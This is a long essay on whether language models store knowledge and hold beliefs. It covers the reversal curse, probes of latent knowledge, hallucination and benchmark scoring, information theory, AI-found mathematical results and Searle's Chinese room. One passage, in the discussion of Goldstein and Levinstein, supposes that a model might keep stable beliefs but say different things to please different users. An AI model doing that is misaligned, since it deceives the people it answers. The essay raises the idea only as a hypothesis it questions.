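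GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because the researchers could not check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

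The recall mechanism suggests that training on sentences that begin with Tom Cruise teaches the network to add his mother to the attributes at his name, but not to add anything at hers. Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieval rather than logic.

Several remedies now exist. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which removed much of the asymmetry. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of only at the end. It did better than GPT-4o at recalling the line that precedes a given line of a poem. A standard model that reasons at length before answering can also get round the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling the mother of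 each, although it still stores the fact in only one direction.

It doesn't clearly follow that GPT-4 did not believe Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother. Some cognitive scientists hold that human beliefs are also fragmented, so people can update one belief without changing others that logically depend on it (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A model's beliefs, if it has any, might just be more fragmented than ours.

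### Answers a model has but doesn't give

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) found a more extreme gap between having a fact and producing it in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, a model could learn the text word for word and still answer almost none of the test questions. When each biography came in several wordings, the model answered most of them. The varied wording apparently led the model to associate the facts with the person's name rather than with the preceding words of one particular text.

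Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such a gap in ordinary models. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, and defined the model's knowledge as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer scores higher than three of the wrong ones, K is 0.75. The score can be external (the probability the model gives the answer) or internal (the output of a probe). A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given feature from a model's internal activity, in this case whether the answer was correct.

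They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. K was on average 40% higher by the internal score than by the external one. For some questions, the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of candidates, the probe scored it above every wrong answer.

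People, too, can seem to know a word they can't produce when asked. Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read students definitions of rare words. Students who felt they were about to recall the word, but couldn't, guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time.

How much Gekhman's result shows depends on the probe. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and the probe had learned from labelled examples how correct answers appear in the model's internal states. It might partly have learned to detect signs of a merely plausible answer, such as how specific it is. The definition of K also doesn't require the model to use the information. The models seem to store these answers, because someone with the right tool can recover them, but that is not yet evidence that the models believe them.

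### Answers a model gives but doesn't have

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from an easier task. Mix valid statements with an equal number of random errors, and try to tell which are which. One could use a language model to do this, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that seldom generated errors would give them little probability, so this method would sort the statements well. It follows that if *no* method can sort them well, the model must often generate errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

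rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. For a birthday the middle term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the best possible sorter is wrong about 10% of such statements, a model with a small δ will generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

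Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn one only by seeing it in training, and seeing it once may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This agrees with Chiang's idea that a compressed model fills in what it has lost, and it adds an estimate of how often.

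A model could still avoid the errors by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't teach it to because of how models are tested. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In OpenAI's results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this scoring puts the older o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, with 24% correct against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

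"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model whose confidence is accurate therefore scores best by saying "I don't know" whenever that confidence is below 0.75.

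The proof treats the model as a black box, but Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. So the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The same kind of mistake would occur without intervention when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the weights hold no answer.

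### What would make it a belief

A confident false answer and a confident true one can look exactly alike, so output alone is a poor guide to belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet:

- Accuracy: it should track the truth, at least on subjects where the model is well informed.
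- Coherence: if it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for geography, chemistry and everything else.
- Use: the model should actually employ it to produce its output.

Early truth probes met the first condition but failed the second. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, then tested them on the negations of those sentences. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on the negations. The probes had apparently learned a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those on Wikipedia.

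Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure, and largely repaired it, in *Truth is Universal*. They found that two directions in a model's internal activity distinguish true from false. Call them g and s. Moving from a false sentence to a true one shifts the activity by g + s if the sentence is affirmative, but by g − s if it contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns to look along g + s. On negated sentences, the shift it registers is

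(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²,

which is negative whenever s is longer than g. The probe then calls true negations false, and so does worse than chance. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate g, and theirs separated true from false statements with about 94% accuracy. That is a real gain in coherence and uniformity. It doesn't establish use, and even a good probe may be detecting what people commonly say is true.

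Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to models more directly. Cappelen and Dever infer beliefs from the fact that models answer questions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an even shorter argument, that models know Paris is the capital of France, and whatever knows something believes it, so models have beliefs. But the paper also points out that a model's knowing something is different from our learning it by using the model. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer, for example, even though the thermometer doesn't believe anything.

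Even if the argument from answering shows that models have beliefs, as Cappelen and Dever claim, it doesn't show which ones. A quiz contestant who guesses "Canberra" has answered the question. The guess requires some beliefs, such as one about what the host asked, but not the belief that Canberra is the capital. Similarly, a model can answer a question about someone's birthday by making up a date.

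Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because belief requires stable dispositions to act. They think models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but they offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has stable beliefs but says different things to please different users. The second reply needs independent support, since otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as lying.

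Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that nothing counts as a belief unless its owner can revise it in response to evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but within a conversation it can take in a correction and answer accordingly. They conclude that a model might have occurrent beliefs even if its stored representations never change and so fail Helton's test.

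Instability can be measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), an honesty test that asks models about the same matter in several ways, reports that larger models give consistent answers more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds.

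They then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, underlies all 16 answers to a case. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

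This makes instability much less of a worry, at least for recent models and yes-or-no questions. It also helps with Millière and Buckner's point that any single way of measuring a model's confidence is unreliable, because Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as one noisy measurement among many. But the patients were new to the models, so the models formed any beliefs about them on reading the prompt, and did so afresh each of the 16 times. In Audi's terms, the experiment is evidence of very stable dispositions to believe. Whether that is enough for belief depends on the theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories and finds that nearly all of them allow language agents, which use a model to plan and act, to have beliefs. Byrne, who rejects the idea that belief is a disposition, would require more.

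### Human memory also reconstructs

Psychologists have long held that people rebuild their memories, so rebuilding answers does not set language models apart from people. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another group how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later they asked whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

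Tooming and Miyazono (2024), in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, collect other cases. People who draw a photograph from memory tend to include more of the scene than the photograph showed, and people also combine parts of different experiences into a memory of something that never happened. Hardly anyone now denies that memory generates new content, but philosophers still disagree about whether it generates new *justification*, meaning good reason to believe.

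Preservationists say that memory can preserve a reason to believe something but can't create one. If I remember that there was beer in the fridge yesterday, my reason to believe it comes from having seen the beer. Generationists say that memory sometimes does create a reason. One supposed example is someone who remembers a detail they didn't notice at the time. Tooming and Miyazono doubt that this is enough, because seeing the detail had already given the person a reason to believe it, even though they weren't paying attention to it. Another supposed example is someone who learns a concept and then understands what they once saw, but learning the concept only lets them use a reason they already had.

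Tooming and Miyazono's own case for generationism relies on how memory completes events. In an experiment by Brent Strickland and Frank Keil (2011), people watched a film of someone kicking a ball, with the moment of contact cut out. If the film then showed the ball flying off, many people remembered seeing the contact. They were wrong about the film, but in ordinary life, when someone swings a foot at a ball and it flies off, the foot has nearly always hit it, so a memory that fills the gap this way is usually right. A preservationist can reply that the reason to believe the contact happened comes from general knowledge about kicking, plus an inference. Tooming and Miyazono therefore have to show that memory does something here that inference could not, and they think the evidence gives this some support.

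A process that fills gaps works well when the missing part follows a pattern, as a kick does, but badly when it is arbitrary, like a birthday. This is as true of people as it is of models.

### Generation without storage?

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz takes the comparison much further. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), he imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and that an algorithm can predict the right side of each tablet from the left. The algorithm would be a great discovery, but nobody would yet know what the symbols mean. Language models, he argues, are such an algorithm for our own texts. A model gives each word a position in a space of many dimensions, and only the word's relations to other words define that position. In his words, "There is no content at the address." Since a model can talk using only these relations,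 Barenholtz concludes that language is "autogenerative", meaning it produces its own continuation, and that this is the best available explanation of how language works in people too. He has extended the idea to memory and cognition in a series of essays, one of which calls the brain's internal map an illusion.

Barenholtz's claim that machines have "no content" is too strong if it means that they store nothing. Models can hold whole novels in their weights, and when a model is asked for a state capital, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The weights therefore store particular facts, though not as sentences. Barenholtz may mean only that these facts have no meaning for the model. That claim is compatible with storage, since an atlas or a hard disk can store a great deal of information that means nothing to it.

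The inference from machines to people is weaker still. According to John Bishop, a reader who commented on the essay, Barenholtz doesn't say that the brain is a language model, only that it is hard to avoid the conclusion that language works this way in people too. But a model's success shows only that predicting text is one way to produce fluent language, not that people produce it that way. Another reader, Phillip Hart, objects that children learn words by hearing caregivers use them for particular people and things, and that the patterns a model learns exist only because people used words this way. Bishop adds that the linguist Roy Harris might have objected that the structure a model finds belongs to an archive of past speech, not to language itself.

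Supporting this step requires evidence from people, and there is some. In *Shared Computational Principles for Language Processing in Humans and Deep Language Models*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from nine patients with implanted electrodes as they listened to a podcast. The recordings contained information about the next word before the patients heard it. So the brain does predict words, but it could also be doing much else, including storing things.

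The evidence on memory goes against Barenholtz. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could still hold a fluent conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Generating language and forming such memories evidently depend on partly different systems. Reconstructing a memory also still requires stored information. *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model of human memory in which every act of recall is a reconstruction. One network compresses an image, such as a red 6, and can also generate combinations it has never seen, such as a red 5. A second network compresses the result further into a key, and the system stores each experience under its key. To recall an experience, the system finds the closest key and rebuilds the image from what is stored there. The model reproduces several typical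 human errors, including memories distorted towards the general idea of what happened.

D'Alessandro and colleagues built the file into their model, so it shows that storage and reconstruction are compatible, not that the brain has both. More direct evidence comes from mice. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2012) labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while a mouse received shocks in one box. When they later used light to activate those cells in a different box, where the mouse had never been shocked, it froze in fear. It would be hard to explain why those particular cells had this effect if memory involved no stored content.

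## Whether a generator can add information

When a person's memory fills a gap, the new detail is usually a guess based on what the person already knew. Many people think a language model can do no more than this. Everything in its output comes from the prompt, the weights or chance. The weights come from the training text, and chance carries no information about anything. A model therefore seems able only to rearrange what people have given it, and two theorems appear to prove this.

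### Two theorems about processing

The data processing inequality applies whenever W influences X, X influences Y, and W has no other route to Y. It uses mutual information, I(W;X), which is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces one's uncertainty about W. The inequality is

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

Changing a message cannot make it more informative about its source. In Dretske's office example, the draw among eight employees generates 3 bits of information. Suppose rain smudges the memo so that it could equally well name either of two employees. The memo then carries 2 bits about the draw. A secretary can retype it, translate it or toss a coin between the two names, but the new version will carry at most 2 bits about the draw. For a language model, W is the world, X is the training text and Y is the output.

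The other theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If a procedure f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. One can always describe a result by giving the starting material and the procedure. A model's output, however long, is therefore never much more complex than its training text, the training procedure, the prompt and any random numbers put together.

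The data processing inequality limits what a model can work out from its training text and prompt. If neither carries any information about a stranger's birthday, the model can't work it out, however long it reasons. Searching the web or running an experiment can raise this limit, because either can give the model new information about the world.

But the theorems also have an odd consequence, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are short, so a short program can regenerate the trained network, and by the Kolmogorov bound the network has hardly any information. Yet it plays better than any human, and its weights take up megabytes.

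### The factors of RSA-896

Factoring shows that the theorems leave out how long a computation takes. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but there is no publicly known way for today's computers to recover the primes quickly from the product. RSA encryption depends on this difference. The RSA Factoring Challenges, which began in 1991, are published numbers that anyone can try to factor. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the record at that time was an 829-bit number, which took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core to factor.

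In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a larger number, the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics chip, at a cost of roughly $414,000. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026).

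Weis's answer had no information in Shannon's sense. Only one pair of primes has that product, so given the number, the probability of the right pair was already 1, and log₂(1/1) = 0. For the same reason, the answer doesn't carry information by Dretske's definition. Under the Kolmogorov bound, the factors add no information either, because a short program can find them from the number if it runs for long enough. But as far as anyone knows, nobody had the factors before September, and whoever has them can calculate the number's secret key.

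Neither theorem accounts for how much computation it takes to derive something from one's data. Both treat whatever follows from the data as something one already has. The same omission causes trouble for defining a fact as stored if someone can recover it. RSA-896 was public for years, and someone did eventually recover its factors, so by that definition any book that printed the number also stored the factors. A more sensible definition would require that recovery take reasonably little computation. Storing then becomes a matter of degree, like implicit belief.

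Ordinary calculation can give people information they lacked, even with no new input from the world, and this does not depend on AI. Lu's coding agents helped write and tune the software, but the method was the general number field sieve, a known algorithm.

### The scandal of deduction

The same problem arises in logic. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out nothing that the premises left open, so on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory it has no content beyond theirs. A theorem of pure logic rules out nothing at all, so it has no content. In the early 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", because people obviously learn things from proofs. In a sudoku, for example, the printed digits rule out every completed grid but one, so the solution adds no content to them, yet it can take half an hour to find.

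Bar-Hillel and Carnap were aware of this, and described their measure as information for an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. For a less ideal person, deriving a result can do more than change how confident they feel. Someone who has the factors of an RSA number can read messages that someone with only the number can't.

Hintikka's own solution is to list the kinds of world a sentence seems to allow, described up to a certain level of detail. Some of these descriptions contain hidden contradictions, and no mechanical method finds all of them. A proof that eliminates one of these descriptions adds what he called surface information. It doesn't change depth information, which is calculated as if every contradictory description had already been removed.

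The solution works only where no mechanical method exists. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that it does not cover the logic of "and", "or" and "not", where you can always check every combination of true and false. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so a proof that avoids checking them all is surely informative. Factoring is similar, since dividing by every smaller number would eventually work. A satisfactory account therefore has to include how much computing the receiver can do.

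### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, propose such an account for machine learning. They begin with three principles that follow from the standard theories and conflict with what happens in practice:

- *Deterministic processing adds no information.* Yet AlphaZero learned chess strategy from the rules, and training on text that other models have generated can improve a model.
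- *The order of the data makes no difference.* In Shannon's theory, H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y), where H is the average number of bits needed. Yet predicting two primes and then their product is much easier than predicting the product and then the primes.
- *A model can at best match the process that produced its data.* Yet the author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, while a model that predicts the name before the book reveals it has to reason from the clues.

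Their remedy is to limit the observer to programs that run within a fixed time T, and to split the information in two. Among all programs P that finish in time and assign probabilities to the data X, they take the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X).

The length of the best program, |P|, is the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures structure. The remaining term measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time. A file of random passwords has a lot of randomness and almost no structure, while the repeated pattern 0101 has very little of either.

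Secure random number generators show how much the time limit matters. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from real randomness. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the string has 256 bits of information in Shannon's theory, but about a million, nearly all of them random, for an observer who can't find the seed. A deterministic program has greatly increased the information for that observer, though the added information is useless. Finzi and colleagues prove this assuming that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

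Since nobody can search through all programs, the researchers train neural networks and use the training record to estimate epiplexity. The simpler of their two methods takes the number of bits the model used to encode each piece of data when it first came up, subtracts the number the finished model would use, and adds up the differences. If four tokens take 10, 6, 4 and 3 bits at first, and 3 bits each at the end, the estimate is 7 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the number of bits never falls, and small for very simple data, because it falls at once. A stricter method, in which one network learns from another's output, usually gives figures several times lower but a similar ranking, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

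One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models on 100 million tokens per rule to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Randomness for the model | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's | Low | Low |
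| 30 | Its left neighbour's, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

In Shannon's theory, the last row adds 0 bits under all three rules because the first row determines it. But how well the models learned to predict it depended on the rule. Rule 15 shifts the pattern along the row and flips every bit at each step, which a model learns quickly. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the last row was as unpredictable to them as 64 coin tosses. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they found more regularities.

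Another experiment bears on the murder mystery. The researchers ran rule 30 for only 4 steps, on rows of 32 cells, and hid the first few cells of the starting row from the model. Producing this data takes only the rule and a step that deletes cells. Predicting it takes more, because the model has to work out which starting rows fit what it has seen so far. With 5 hidden cells there are 2⁵ = 32 candidates. The models' average loss fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible, and epiplexity rose as the task required more of this inference. The models had learned to make an inference that the program generating their data never makes. This is good evidence against the third principle, though on a toy problem.

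However, epiplexity doesn't measure meaning. Rule 54 produces plenty of structure even though the cells in these rows don't stand for anything. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity counts structure regardless of content, so it can't guarantee that the structure will be useful, though sometimes it is. They trained models on chess games with the final position printed before the moves, which forces a model to work backwards, and found higher epiplexity than with the normal order. After further training, these models solved chess puzzles about as well as those trained on the normal order, but judged more accurately which side was ahead.

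More structure also doesn't mean a better grasp of the subject. A model that wrote out the intermediate rows for rule 54 at first did worse than one that didn't. With enough computing, it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the rule, and its epiplexity dropped sharply. The other model still relied on a large collection of approximate patterns. Most people would say the model with the rule understood the process better, even though it had less structure.

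### New theorems from models

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that models only rearrange existing information, because proofs need no new observations. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a result is new, whether the model derived it instead of copying it, and whether the model understands it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report on SoylentNews, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, so the solutions were neither new nor derived by the model.

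By May 2026 language models were producing new mathematical results, but one could still call them rearrangements of existing ideas. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, it combined ideas from several fields without inventing any technique. That summer Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many formulas to try, and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines. On this view the counterexample is like the factors of RSA-896, in that a machine found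 it by searching through a very large number of possibilities.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, doesn't fit that description. It concerns colouring a set of points under rules that each link two points, so that the colour of one leaves exactly one permitted colour for the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if that fails. But the conjecture implies that if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, then with enough colours, finding one that obeys even 1% can be extremely hard. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

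OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for many years. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing a message that lets a test detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Researchers already had two well-known candidates, the long code and the short code, and the proof uses neither. These were her first impressions on the evening of the release, but few people were better placed to recognise a familiar construction. She also found the paper horribly written, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

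Even a new code consists of old symbols and definitions, but so does every proof a human has written. If "rearranging" covers any derivation from what one already has, then mathematicians only rearrange too, and the claim is not specific to models. If it means recombining known techniques, it was a fair description of the unit distance result, but Moshkovitz's account is strong evidence that it is false of the new code.

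The invariant subspace problem is a harder case for Blumberg's view, because its solution is also a counterexample. When a globe turns about its axis, most points move, but the axis stays where it is and the plane of the equator maps onto itself. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces. The question was whether every transformation of a certain kind (a bounded linear operator) on a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a transformation, constructed by one of its internal Claude models, that has no such subspace.

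According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It uses transformations that reduce everything to zero when repeated often enough, and adds small disturbances that make it possible to pass to an infinite limit. Every transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions has an invariant subspace, so the required property appears only in the limit. No machine could have found this by testing candidates one at a time, because ruling out infinitely many subspaces for even one candidate takes a proof. The paper is five pages long (Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*). Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the formal version, and three separate proof checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).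 The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians had known counterexamples for decades in the broader class of Banach spaces, which need not have angles.

Checking a proof doesn't show whether it was copied, so that question needs other evidence. One kind is a correct result that contradicts the earlier literature, since a model that repeated what it had read would have repeated the mistake. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found one of the first Banach-space counterexamples, posted a paper claiming that the answer for Hilbert spaces was the opposite of what Claude later proved. Quanta Magazine reported another case, in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible.

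OpenAI's proofs can't have come from the prompts either. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that solutions took an average of about three hours of computing. The prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. After OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished research. The company denies it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nobody is known to have raised a similar doubt about the Unique Games proof or the invariant subspace counterexample, and experts had sought a solution to both problems for decades. The best explanation is that the models derived these results.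 Their training text supplied definitions and earlier results, from which the models worked out, over hours of computation, consequences that nobody had yet found.

Whether the models understand what they proved is a separate question. Factoring software also derives results that nobody had, and no one thinks it understands numbers. Lean verified every step of the Unique Games proof by applying formal rules to symbols. Mathematicians also had reason to believe the proofs before they understood them. The day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost none of them had been understood by a human yet.

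Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of two properties of the new test, and it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper. A teacher would take the same work from a student as a sign that the student had begun to understand the proof. For a model, it is a sign of understanding only if one can't get the same answer by following rules for symbols without knowing what the symbols are about.

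## The Chinese room: whether following rules can amount to understanding

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that one can always get the same answer that way. His main target was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but readers will say he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had a "script" describing what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that a computer running such a program literally understands the story.

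Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't know what the Chinese ones are about.

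Searle concludes that he understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French less well than English and German less well still, but he holds that the computer has no understanding at all.

The basic idea is older than the Chinese room. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person who did not know how to play chess could carry out on paper. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to each other and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

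### The argument premise by premise

In 1984 Searle generalized the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

"Formal" means that a program distinguishes symbols only by their shape. Its rules can identify a character by its pattern of strokes, but not as "the character that means hamburger". The Chinese room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, since the man follows all the rules for manipulating the symbols but apparently doesn't understand what any of them mean.

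Some critics object that a running computer is a physical system, with effects that no list of instructions has. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle would probably answer that a recipe specifies flour, whereas a program can run on almost anything; his own example is a computer made from toilet paper and small stones. Chalmers thinks a running program gives all these materials the same pattern of cause and effect, and that a mind may depend only on that pattern. They disagree about whether understanding depends on the material, as crumbliness does, or is like being a clock, which many materials allow.

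By "by themselves" in the conclusion, Searle means that nothing could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He accepts that a digital computer can think, because the brain is one, in the sense that some program describes what it does. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't prove that a computer running a language model understands nothing. That conclusion also requires Searle's claim that ordinary computers, unlike brains, have nothing else that could produce understanding.

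### Who in the room might understand

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, his notes and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This response assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, then the person does too. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubted this, because parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, imagines asking the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao. Searle's own memories and opinions would play no part in the answers. The same program might also answer questions in Korean,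 with different memories, while denying that it knew any Chinese. The behaviour would then suggest two minds, neither of them Searle's. Cole and others call these virtual minds, comparing them to video game characters, who are distinct from the console that runs them.

Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe that something in the room understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and he disputes that good answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also has inputs, outputs and a process in between, and that an observer could interpret its contents as information too. But an observer could interpret digestion as a Chinese conversation only by inventing a code afterwards, and that code would fail at the next question. The room's answers keep making sense when the questions change. Still, Searle is right that the systems reply gives no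 independent evidence that the room understands. It shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the whole system lacks understanding.

### Robots and water pipes

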